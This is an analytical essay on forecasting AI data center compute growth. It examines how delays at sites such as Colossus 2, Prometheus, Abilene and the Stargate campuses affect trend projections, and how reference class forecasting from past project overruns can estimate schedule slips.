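The size of the largest AI data center may plateau in this way. In June 2026, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that no site was likely to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Cottier expected the largest site to return to trend by early 2028, when QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion should be complete. The table compares the June projections with a trend line that starts at 93,000 H100e in August 2024 and grows 3.3x a year, as in Cottier's fit.

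| Date | Largest site (H100e) | Trend line (H100e) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 0.9 million | 2 months ahead |
| End of September 2027 | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 3.9 million | 13 months behind |
| Mid-November 2027 | 3.5 million (QTS Cedar Rapids) | 4.6 million | 3 months behind |
| January 2028 | 3.7 million (Hyperion) | 5.3 million | 4 months behind |

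By September 2027 the data would show no growth for 15 months, while the longest earlier gap between records was under six. This would look like a severe slowdown, but by January 2028 the record would have more than tripled in about three months. Growth from July 2026 to January 2028 would be 2.2x a year, partly because Colossus 2 started above the trend line and Hyperion would end below it. Even after the "return to trend", the largest site would be about four months behind, which might be a small permanent delay or an error in the estimates. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 has risen from 1.1 million to 1.5 million H100e since June, a change equal to about three months of growth.

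Chips have already gone through a plateau of this kind. According to Epoch AI, computing power per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. The gain since 2023 has averaged 49% a year, but a trend fitted in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress.

Catching up after a delay takes very fast growth. If compute normally grows by a factor of g a year but stands still for p years, it has to grow by a factor of g^((p + r) ÷ r) a year to return to trend over the next r years. If the trend is 4x a year, making up a one-year standstill in two years takes 8x growth a year. The compute of the largest data center can grow that fast when a single huge site opens, but the world's compute stock can't easily do so, because chip factories would have to raise output several times over.

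### What two or three late data points can show

After one year at 3x instead of 4x, compute is exactly where a one-time delay of 2.5 months would have left it. The two cases then move apart slowly:

| Years since the change | One-time delay of 2.5 months | Growth of 3x instead of 4x | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% of projection | 75% of projection | 1.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 56% | 1.3 |
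| 3 | 75% | 42% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 75% | 32% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 75% | 24% | 3.2 |

At year two, the late-start and slower-growth cases differ by a factor of 1.3. For the record-setting data centers, Cottier expected the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate 80% of the time, and the true opening date within three months. Even the most reliable estimates of training compute for single models have a margin of a factor of 3, and the two cases don't differ by that much until year five.

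Given Cottier's error margins, a short series of estimates also gives only a rough measure of growth. Suppose the largest site grows 3x a year and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The growth rate measured from two estimates a year apart would then fall between 1.5x and 6x 90% of the time. Three yearly estimates narrow this range to between 2.1x and 4.2x, which still includes 4x. Five yearly estimates narrow it to between 2.6x and 3.5x, which excludes 4x.

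Adding more data points within a short period helps less than waiting for data that cover a longer one. Cottier had ten record-holders, but they covered less than two years. Cottier's central estimate of the growth rate was 3.3x, but simulating the errors 1,000 times gave fitted rates of 2.3x at the 5th percentile and 5.1x at the 95th.

Uneven progress adds to the difficulty caused by measurement error. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studies the falling costs of 53 technologies and compares two models of this unevenness. In the "trend-stationary" model, a bad year has no lasting effect and costs return to the old trend line, as in a plateau with catch-up. In the other model, a random walk with drift, each year's change is the average change plus a random shock. These shocks are permanent, so a bad year has the same effect as a one-time delay. Slower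 growth would change the average itself.

Most of the series, often only 15 or 20 points long, were much too short for the standard statistical tests that tell the two models apart. Farmer and Lafond therefore compared the models' forecasts and favored the random walk, which was more accurate on average, especially over short periods. A random walk forecast extends the trend from the latest data point instead of from the fitted line, and does not assume that lost time will be made up. This is a sensible default for compute too, unless there is a specific reason to expect a catch-up, such as a large site already under construction.

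For the random walk, Farmer and Lafond derived the expected size of forecast errors:

mean squared error = K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, measured in logarithms, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead being forecast. The τ in the last bracket reflects the accumulation of new shocks, and τ² ÷ m reflects error in the estimated trend.

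If a typical yearly shock is worth three months of growth, a five-year forecast based on only five past yearly changes has a typical error of about 13 months, even when the underlying growth rate never changes. That is about as large as the 12.5-month delay caused by five years of growth at 3x a year instead of 4x. With fifteen past changes, the error falls to about eight months. Three months may be too low an estimate for the typical shock. In Farmer and Lafond's data, it was worth about six months of average progress for transistors, seven for hard disks and ten for DRAM memory chips. Those data measure costs rather than quantities of compute, so the comparison is loose.

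Even a long data series may not show whether a trend's level or its growth rate changed. In 2024, Epoch AI tested whether growth in the training compute of frontier models had changed since 2010. It compared steady growth with a change in the growth rate and with a sudden break in level, and only allowed breaks that left at least ten models on each side. Both alternatives scored better than steady growth in all 1,000 resamplings of the data. A break in level scored better than a change in growth rate when the data included two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but very slightly worse when they were excluded. Without them, the change in growth rate could have happened at any time from late 2016 to mid-2019. The estimates of growth after the break ranged from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of 6.5 over five years.

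Growth is even harder to estimate for recent periods. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. In its latest chip sales figures, growth in the computing power sold each quarter may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the change was not statistically significant and might be only a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips are included.

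Confusing a late start with slower growth matters little in a projection one or two years ahead, because the two cases differ by less than the error in most of the data. For a five-year projection, the forecaster needs to know why the first sites were late. If a transformer shortage held up one site and the developer has started the next two on schedule, a one-time delay is the better assumption. If each new site needs a larger grid connection that takes longer to build, growth is probably slowing, even if only one site is late so far.

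## Measuring how late current AI data centers are

In 2026 three research firms estimated how far new data centers were falling behind their promised dates. Their findings ranged from hardly any delay to half of the projects being late. The estimates differed mostly because the firms counted different projects and took the promised dates from different sources.

### Three estimates for 2026

SynMax sells satellite data on construction sites to investors and suppliers. Its analysts look for milestones such as cleared land and new foundations, then check them against permits, company statements and interviews. A Financial Times report from spring 2026 used this data and found that about 40% of US data center projects due that year looked likely to open more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.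 OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, which is building the Stargate site in Milam County, replied that their projects were on schedule.

SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* defines a delay as the gap between progress at the site and the opening date in a company's earnings guidance or in the records of SynMax's partner IIR Energy. By that measure, several projects due in the next few quarters were ahead of schedule, while about 4.5 GW had moved to late 2027. SynMax also doubted the new dates, because half the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, but many of those due in late 2027 had not cleared theirs that far ahead.

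Sightline Climate, a market research firm, expected 30% to 50% of the large data centers due worldwide in 2026 to be late, Latitude Media reported. Its list had 140 projects totaling at least 16 GW of capacity. Only 5 GW was under construction, and a quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed a power source. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects had run late. Sightline's Olivia Wang expected 2026 to be worse because developers had planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labor and equipment.

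In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same 30% to 50% estimate from a firm called Currence. This estimate and Sightline's probably come from one dataset, because both firms report tracking 777 projects, with 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. A forecaster should therefore count the two estimates once.

The third firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a forecast of data center capacity to technology companies and investors. It replied in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Over six months, the firm's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, build for themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation sites, which developers build and rent out.

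Both firms have a financial interest in their answers, because SynMax's data is worth more if companies' own dates are unreliable and SemiAnalysis's data is worth more if rival datasets are unreliable. Both share their project-by-project figures only with paying clients, so outsiders can't recompute the percentages.

### Announced, under construction or energized

The share of projects running late depends heavily on which projects are counted. Counting every announced project produces a high delay rate, because developers can announce a data center before they have land, permits, power or a customer, and many announced projects never had a realistic completion date. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of connection requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand.

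Knuhtsen and colleagues give two examples. Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. Cloudburst, in San Marcos, Texas, planned to open 50 MW in the third quarter of 2026 and later moved that to the fourth. Some public estimates list the project's full 1.2 GW as due in 2026, so measuring delays against them would count 24 times as much capacity as late.

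SemiAnalysis also argues that Sightline missed much of the construction under way. Bloomberg had used Sightline's data to report that about 12 GW was due in the US in 2026 and 5 GW was being built. According to SemiAnalysis, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own sites.

Sightline's figures support this objection. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW were delayed, 8 to 11 GW would still open on time. Yet only 5 GW was under construction early in the year, and a large data center usually takes more than a year to power up after getting its permits. Either Sightline undercounted construction or its delay estimate was too low.

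Sightline had counted nine cancellations in total, though some news outlets went further and wrote that half of all planned data centers had been canceled or delayed. A high delay rate also doesn't mean that construction is shrinking. The 16 GW due in 2026 was nearly triple what the industry had built the year before. Even if half of it slipped, the remaining 8 GW would be a record.

A different weakness of the SemiAnalysis percentages is that they measure changes in the firm's own forecast. Suppose a developer promises to open a site in June, but SemiAnalysis forecasts December all along. If the site opens in December, it is six months late but the forecast hasn't changed. Early and late sites can also cancel out in a total. Half of 2026 was still to come when SemiAnalysis published its figures. The firm also puts speculative projects in 2028 or later, so its revisions would probably be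 small even if developers' promises were unreliable.

The estimates are compatible because developers may often miss their dates even when a careful forecast of total capacity hardly changes. A projection that adds up announcements needs a large correction, while one that starts from SemiAnalysis's capacity forecast may need almost none.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis agree that the worst delays are among newer developers. Core Scientific, for example, planned to deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025. After satellite images in October showed several buildings without chillers, SemiAnalysis predicted that Core Scientific would miss that date. These delays matter for frontier training because some of the largest sites depend on newcomers. Crusoe had never built a large data center before it started on Stargate's Abilene site.

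None of these percentages gives the number of months to subtract. Suppose 40% of all new capacity arrives six months late and the rest arrives on time. A compute stock that should grow 2.5x a year would then be at

0.6 + 0.4 × 2.5^(−0.5) ≈ 85% of plan

A 15% shortfall at that growth rate equals a delay of about two months. The six months is only an assumption, since SynMax's 40% is the share of projects more than three months late, and we can't work out their average delay or their share of capacity from it.

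### Five sites due to pass 1 GW

Epoch AI's forecasts from November 2025 offer a cleaner test, because the sites, dates and threshold are public. It expected five data centers to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026, but its site records now give IT power instead. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, facility power is usually about 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. A site therefore passes 1 GW when its IT power reaches between 710 and 830 MW.

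| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Latest estimate | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By June 15, 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | Full size is only 0.8 to 0.9 GW | Last phase 3 months late |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 | 8 to 14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 (unconfirmed) | About 4 months |

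All five sites should have passed 1 GW by the end of July. Two had.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that the site's IT power rose from 626 MW in December to 910 MW on March 23, when five more buildings started operating. Epoch AI inferred that date from how long earlier buildings had taken. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, which draws on the firm's own satellite analysis, reports that the site passed 1 GW the same month.

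Colossus 2 went from 490 MW of IT power on April 6 to 946 MW on June 15, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. It could have crossed the threshold at any time in those ten weeks, so the delay may be little more than a month. The site then caught up. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and now puts the figure at 1.475 million. A forecaster who extended the spring delay to the end of the year would have removed compute from the projection that arrived on time.

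The last two buildings at Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site in Fayetteville, Georgia, opened in June. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site's IT power at 636 MW, its full planned size. The site falls short of 1 GW because it was planned to be smaller, so the shortfall doesn't measure delay. The site may actually have reached 1 GW, since Epoch AI expects one in five of its power estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

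Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has the longest delay. It combines ordinary buildings with large weatherproof tents, many of which depend on new gas power plants nearby. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* records that in late August, twelve tents in the north of the site looked finished but were not yet connected to their power plants. Epoch AI estimated that two plants would be fully running by November 30, bringing the site to 676 MW of IT power, still a little short of 1 GW of facility power. The last six tents need a third plant, due in the third quarter of 2028.

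Part of this delay comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five data centers and one tent from Prometheus after an industry expert said they weren't among the site's AI facilities. This cut the site's final size from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Adding the 0.2 million back, at the same power per H100e, would have put the site above 1 GW at the end of November, still six months late.

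The full build has slipped further than the first gigawatt. In January, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported Epoch AI's projection that Prometheus would exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026. Epoch AI now expects the site to reach about that much facility power in the third quarter of 2028.

The three sites that have passed 1 GW were two to four months late. Their average of about three months understates the typical delay, because the most delayed sites are the last to be counted. Including Prometheus at eight months raises the average to four or five. However, Epoch AI describes its milestones as the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached a threshold. Such dates will usually slip a little, so a median forecast needs a smaller deduction for delays.

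### When a finished building isn't running

Abilene shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell when a data center opens. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI put the site's operating capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which Epoch AI took to be IT power. Epoch AI then halved its figure to 0.3 GW and moved its estimated opening date for the last two buildings from July to November.

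The third and fourth buildings looked complete from above on March 24 and, according to building permits, were due to be finished that month. Epoch AI now estimates that they started operating on May 23, but Cleanview found that they still weren't online in June.

Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates November 1. This estimate is based on Building 8 looking in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and on Building 3 opening seven months later, in April. If Building 3 opened on the May date instead, it took eight months, and the same comparison would put Building 8's opening in late November. Using Cleanview's account would put it in December at the earliest.

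Epoch AI has also revised other openings to later dates. In its June analysis of record-holding sites, it estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100e on May 28. The October version gives 419,000 for that date, based partly on infrared drone video that shows which tents are giving off heat. In the June analysis, Epoch AI also expected two more buildings at New Carlisle to open on June 21, about ten days after publication. It now dates their opening to October 19, partly to allow for commissioning, the testing done after a building is finished and before it starts operating.

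Estimated opening dates for the newest data centers are therefore likely to move later as better evidence arrives, so a count of sites that "opened on time" last quarter is probably too high.

### A new design in Wisconsin

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened its first building on April 16, 2026, within weeks of the March date that Epoch AI had forecast. But the site's completion date has slipped by about eight months, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

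Microsoft changed its plans in between. By May, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, it had regraded part of the land for a new nine-building design. Epoch AI's new date assumes an average build time of two years from that point. Epoch AI now expects the campus to have 4.5 million H100e at completion, down from the roughly 5 million it expected in November 2025.

Whether to count this as a slip depends on the purpose. A forecaster projecting compute in early 2028 should subtract the missing capacity, whatever the reason it is missing. But the eight months are weak evidence of how late other sites will be, because they mostly reflect Microsoft's decision to redesign the campus rather than the speed of construction.

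### The other Stargate sites

Abilene was the only one of the seven US Stargate sites operating in April 2026. Vantage was roofing the first building in Shackelford County, SB Energy had steel framing and some roofing up in Milam County, and foundation work had started in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. Three months later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* still showed no IT power online.

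SynMax used Vantage's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County as an example of delay. Vantage had promised only the first building for late 2026. SynMax thought that building might be finished by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic, a slip of perhaps a few months. Tom's Hardware, however, described the whole campus as due in the second half of 2026, and reported that only one of six cleared plots showed signs of building in early April. Epoch AI expects the whole campus to be complete at the end of 2028, so measuring from the 2026 date in Tom's Hardware would give a slip of about two years.

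In Milam County regulatory filings gave October 2026 for the handover of the first building.

### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, which rents out AI computing power, is developing a 300 MW campus in New Jersey with the builder DataOne. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the schedule of its first phases from public statements and satellite images.

| Capacity | Date promised in March 2025 | Outcome |
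|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | About 25 MW running in mid-December |

DataOne had no track record of building data centers in the US. It planned to save time with precast and prefabricated parts, and the shell went up fast. But several suppliers delivered late, which stretched a planned four-month build to six months, and fitting the power and cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the walls. In September an executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered. That month workers were installing the first chillers on the roof, enough for half the load, and in mid-December they were still installing the second batch.

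The length of this project's delay depends on how it is measured. The first 25 MW came three months late and the full 50 MW four or five months late. Construction took 10 or 11 months instead of four, an overrun of six or seven months. At the end of the year, the site had a quarter of the capacity promised for that date.

SemiAnalysis still considers 10 or 11 months very fast for the industry. A projection based on typical build times would have predicted a later opening for this building, so it doesn't need to be reduced to account for the missed deadline. The later phases face a more serious problem because Nebius's partner needs an air permit to run the 400 MW of engines it has ordered to power the campus. Cleanview reports that attempts to get one had repeatedly failed, and that a permit for a larger source of pollution would take years.

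### Stargate in New Mexico

Stargate's site in Doña Ana County, also called Project Jupiter, is the program's largest, with 2.2 GW of planned facility power. Its public schedule had construction starting in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. Construction began roughly on time, but the gas supply is a problem.

The developers first planned to power the campus with two gas-fired systems, each with its own air permit. In New Mexico, a source that emits 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year needs a much stricter permit. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides. In December 2025, the state's environment department replied that the two systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, the department ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision from April to July.

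The gas also needed a new pipeline. Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* describes a 17-mile, $60 million line. The pipeline company Transwestern sought fast-track approval for it in January, and the contract called for it to be in service by August 15, 2026. On March 20 the State Land Office refused to let it cross state land, and in April the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) protested that the application lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office.

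On April 27 Oracle and its partners replaced the turbines with up to 2.45 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells. These emit far less pollution, which should make the air permit easier to get, but the developers had to withdraw their applications and start again. Fuel cells also run on gas, so they need the same pipeline. Transwestern's deadline for fixing its application passed on May 13, and two days later FERC opened a full review that required a study of routes avoiding state land. Transwestern later stated under oath that no workable alternative exists.

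The published dates for this site now differ by years. On June 10, Oracle told investors that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027. In spring, Cleanview considered mid-2027 the earliest likely date for the first buildings. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power to 2029 because of the pipeline. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* puts completion of the entire campus at the end of 2028, based on a stormwater permit plus a year's margin.

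If SemiAnalysis is right, the campus will have no power when Epoch AI expects it to be finished. Satellite images from June 2026 show structural work underway on the main buildings, but they can't show whether the site will have gas. A forecaster needs to follow the pipeline case at FERC and, until it is resolved, should probably treat this site separately instead of applying an average delay. Excluding the site lowers Stargate's planned 9 GW at the end of 2028 by almost a quarter.

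### The largest site by December 2026

Despite these delays, the record for computing power at a single data center has not yet fallen below its trend of doubling every seven months. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power has grown faster because chips now do more work per watt.

Extending the compute trend to early December 2026 gives about 1.48 million H100e, close to Colossus 2's 1.475 million. The record can stay on trend even when most large sites run late, because the trend already includes past delays and only one site has to be ready in time to set a record.

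Keeping up with the trend looks harder from here, because Epoch AI expects a plateau until late 2027. But Colossus 2 has grown since the June projections, and a third building could take it to 1.8 million H100e in February 2027. The record would then be about eight months behind trend at the end of September 2027, compared with 13 months under the June projections.

The return to trend still depends on QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects 4.1 million H100e at the Meta site in the first quarter of 2028, up from the 3.7 million projected in June. If the site opened on January 1, the record would be two or three months behind trend. If it opened at the end of March, the record would be more than five months behind.

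Cedar Rapids may already be late. In June Epoch AI projected that it would have almost 1 million H100e by mid-November 2026, making it the third-largest site in the world. But Cedar Rapids isn't in the top five of Epoch AI's current ranking, where Fairwater Atlanta is fifth with 769,000 H100e. Either the first phase hasn't opened or Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of the site's size. If Cedar Rapids and Hyperion each slipped by four months, as Abilene did, the record would still be six or seven months behind its trend in spring 2028.

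## Choosing comparable past projects

Most of the AI data centers now behind schedule aren't finished, so nobody knows how late they will be. A forecaster can instead use the known delays of other kinds of finished projects, if those projects are similar enough. The usual method is reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster collects comparable finished projects, called a reference class, and adjusts the new project's schedule by their overruns.

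### How the method works

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed basing forecasts on the outcomes of similar past projects. They had found that people planning a task think through its steps and pay too little attention to how similar tasks turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel writing a new school curriculum, whose members expected to need 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

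Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a planning procedure, and the UK government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004. It comes down to four steps:

1. **Choose the class.** It has to be large enough for statistics but narrow enough that the projects are truly comparable.
2. **Find the distribution of overruns.** A project's schedule overrun is its actual duration divided by its planned duration, minus one.
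3. **Place the new project in the distribution.** It goes in the middle unless hard evidence shows that it is riskier or safer than the others.
4. **Apply the uplift.** This is the percentage added to the planned duration, and it depends on how large a chance of being late the planner will accept.

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2018) applies these steps to a planned Swiss nuclear waste store. Of the 200 nuclear projects it used for comparison, half overran their schedules by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 104%. A ten-year plan therefore becomes 14 years for someone who accepts a 50% chance of finishing late, and a little over 20 years for someone who accepts only a 20% chance.

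These percentages apply to the whole planned duration, starting from the decision to build. With a 25% uplift, a data center planned to take 24 months gets six extra months, even if it is 18 months into construction and the owner promises to open it in another six. Applying the 25% to the remaining six months would add only six weeks.

The method corrects for bias whatever its source. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data or poor models caused the errors, projects would come in early about as often as late, and forecasts would have improved over the decades, but neither has happened. He blames optimism and, where projects compete for money or approval, deliberate understatement. An AI developer also has reasons to announce an early date, since an early date helps attract tenants and investors.

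A class of finished projects leaves out abandoned ones, like the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up. According to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027*, almost 600 data center projects with over 30 GW of capacity were once scheduled to open in 2026. SynMax now expects about 200 of them, with around 10 GW, to open that year. A forecaster working from announcements has to estimate separately how many projects will never start, because a schedule uplift doesn't account for them.

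### Overruns by type of project

Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Budzier and Flyvbjerg direct, compiled data on project overruns for the UK transport department in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The table also includes the nuclear class from the Swiss study, in which 177 of the 200 projects were new power plants.

| Project type | Projects | Median schedule overrun | Overrun exceeded by a fifth of projects |
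|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants and waste stores | 200 | 40% | 104% |
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% |
| IT | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |

The typical building was hardly late, but a fifth of buildings took over 68% longer than planned. These long delays raise the mean overrun to 32%. When a source gives one number for a type of project, it therefore matters whether that number is a mean or a median.

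Flyvbjerg has published more figures on cost than on time. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes his 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, which covers more than 16,000 projects of 25 types. On average, nuclear plants cost 120% more than planned and took 65% longer. Solar farms cost just 1% more, the smallest overrun of any type. That 1% can't serve as a schedule uplift because it measures cost, but solar farms do well on time too. A Boston University study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, summarized by the university's Laura Hurley, found that solar and transmission projects often finished early or under budget.

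IT projects have the strangest record. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, summarizes a 2025 paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues that compared 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT. Only about 41% of the IT projects went over budget, against 97% of nuclear plants. But 18% went over by more than half, and those cost 453% more than planned on average. The largest overruns roughly follow a power law:

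share of projects with a cost ratio above x ∝ x^(−α)

For IT projects, the ratio of actual to estimated cost had an α of 0.92. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average of a sample tends to keep rising as more projects are added. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports the same problem in part of the tail. Forecasters should instead use the median and other percentiles, which still exist.

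An AI data center doesn't belong in the IT class, even though it is full of computers. The IT projects in the Oxford data are mostly new software systems, such as a bank's program for complying with a regulation. Their goals shift during the work, and managers have trouble seeing how much is done. Buying and installing 100,000 identical accelerators is a different kind of job, so the IT class's 0% median and 453% tail are weak evidence about it.

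### A megaproject or a row of identical halls?

There are two plausible classes for a gigawatt AI campus, and they lead to very different uplifts.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of Stargate's Abilene campus at $32 billion, with a few thousand construction workers and around two years of building. Its cost alone makes it a megaproject, a label Flyvbjerg uses for anything over $1 billion. Each data center site has its own ground conditions, water supply, grid connection and local politics. Many contractors share the work, and one missing permit can stop all of them.

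Some campuses also need their own power plants, which have often been late and over budget. The average project in the Boston University study took almost two years longer than planned and cost 40% more. Nuclear plants had the longest delays, so two years is probably too much for a gas plant, but gas plants also had significant time and cost overruns. Projects above 1,561 MW had a much higher risk of rising costs. The fuel cells planned for Stargate's New Mexico campus would provide up to 2.45 GW, well above that size.

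The halls that hold the chips are more like a solar farm than a nuclear plant. A developer builds several from one design, so each crew can learn from the previous hall, and the chillers, generators and server racks come from factories. The campus also opens in stages. With six of its eight halls running, it has about three quarters of its compute, whereas a nuclear plant produces nothing until it is complete. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one-off designs and hasty decisions drive the most extreme overruns, and that modular design is a remedy. By that argument, repeated halls should have a fairly low risk of extreme overruns.

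Data on ordinary data centers only partly support this. Atif Ansar, who teaches at Oxford and co-founded the scheduling software company Foresight Works, told Fierce Network (*Optimism could kill the data center boom*) that nine out of ten data centers run late and that the average delay is 34%. At that average, a 24-month project would take about 32 months. nPlan, which also sells schedule forecasts, reports in *The Data Center Delivery Problem* that 60% of data centers slip by more than three months. Both companies have a commercial reason to stress delays, and neither company's figures come with a public list of projects.

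Ansar's average overrun of 34% for data centers is close to the 32% average for buildings in the Oxford data, where the median was only 5%. The typical data center could therefore be slightly late and a few very late. Ansar's finding that nine in ten data centers ran late is more worrying, because only six in ten of the Oxford buildings did. If Ansar's figures are right, the median overrun for data centers is probably well above 5%, though below 34% if a few very late projects pull up the average.

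I expect the modular class to fit best when an experienced developer repeats a design at a site with power already secured. A project by a newcomer that plans to generate its own power is closer to a megaproject.

### Build times to 1 GW

Recorded build times for AI campuses are another source of evidence. Epoch AI published a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, but no site had reached that size at the time, so every figure depended on a projected date. Its database also began with 13 US sites, fewer than the 20 to 30 projects that Oxford Global Projects considers enough for a useful reference class. The database now covers 86 sites worldwide, but few have passed 1 GW.

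The low end of the range has already changed. xAI projected that Colossus 2 would take one year, but it took between 13 and 16 months, an overrun of 8% to 33%.

Ansar's 34% uplift applies to a developer's own promised schedule, but not to Epoch AI's current figure of 2.1 years for a gigawatt site, which already includes the usual delays.

Build times also leave out everything that happens before land clearing starts. CMiC, a construction software company, cites a Wood Mackenzie survey in which power transformers took an average of 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years, to arrive in the second quarter of 2025. On average, a developer who ordered a transformer on the day construction began would receive it about four months after a typical site should have reached 1 GW. Sites that meet Epoch AI's build times must have ordered such equipment well in advance or found it elsewhere.

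Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best-known fast build. xAI says that others estimated it would take 24 months, but that it finished in 122 days and doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92. The company's timeline lists 276 days from groundbreaking to full size, which is 62 days more than those two periods combined.

The case shows that a determined developer can install 100,000 accelerators in four months, but it is a poor guide to how long a gigawatt campus usually takes. xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to build a shell. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, the first 100,000 H100s needed roughly 100 MW, a tenth of what a gigawatt site uses. xAI's Colossus 2 took three to four times as long to reach 1 GW.

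Colossus 1 is also famous because it was fast. If 13 sites come from the same distribution of build times, the fastest will on average fall at about the 7th percentile (1 in 14). With 100 sites, it will fall at about the 1st. As developers build more data centers, the record will therefore get shorter even if the typical build time stays the same. A forecaster can use Colossus 1's 122 days as a lower limit for a small cluster in an existing building, but needs data from all the sites, including slow ones that get little coverage, to estimate the median.

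### Splitting the campus into parts

Choosing between the two classes is easier if the forecaster treats the campus as several projects rather than one. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) recommend dividing a project that has no close match as a whole into parts that do. They examined 59 IT projects whose managers had rated them as highly unique, and found that in every case someone in the same organization or industry had already done a similar project.

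For an AI campus, the parts belong in three classes:

- **Halls** belong with repeated buildings, ideally data centers by the same developer.
- **Power supply** belongs with power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. These need their own permits, and the builder often depends on a utility or regulator. Within this class, a gas plant should get a larger uplift than a transmission line.
- **New fabs** belong in a class of their own, and their uplift goes on the world's chip output, not on one site's opening date.

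Flyvbjerg's 25 project types don't include fabs or accelerators, so any estimate of their typical delay is a rough guess. For a new fab, a one-year delay is a reasonable starting estimate, with a long tail for much longer delays, since Intel has moved its first Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. For a new accelerator, three months is reasonable, since a design flaw delayed Nvidia's Blackwell by about that much in 2024.

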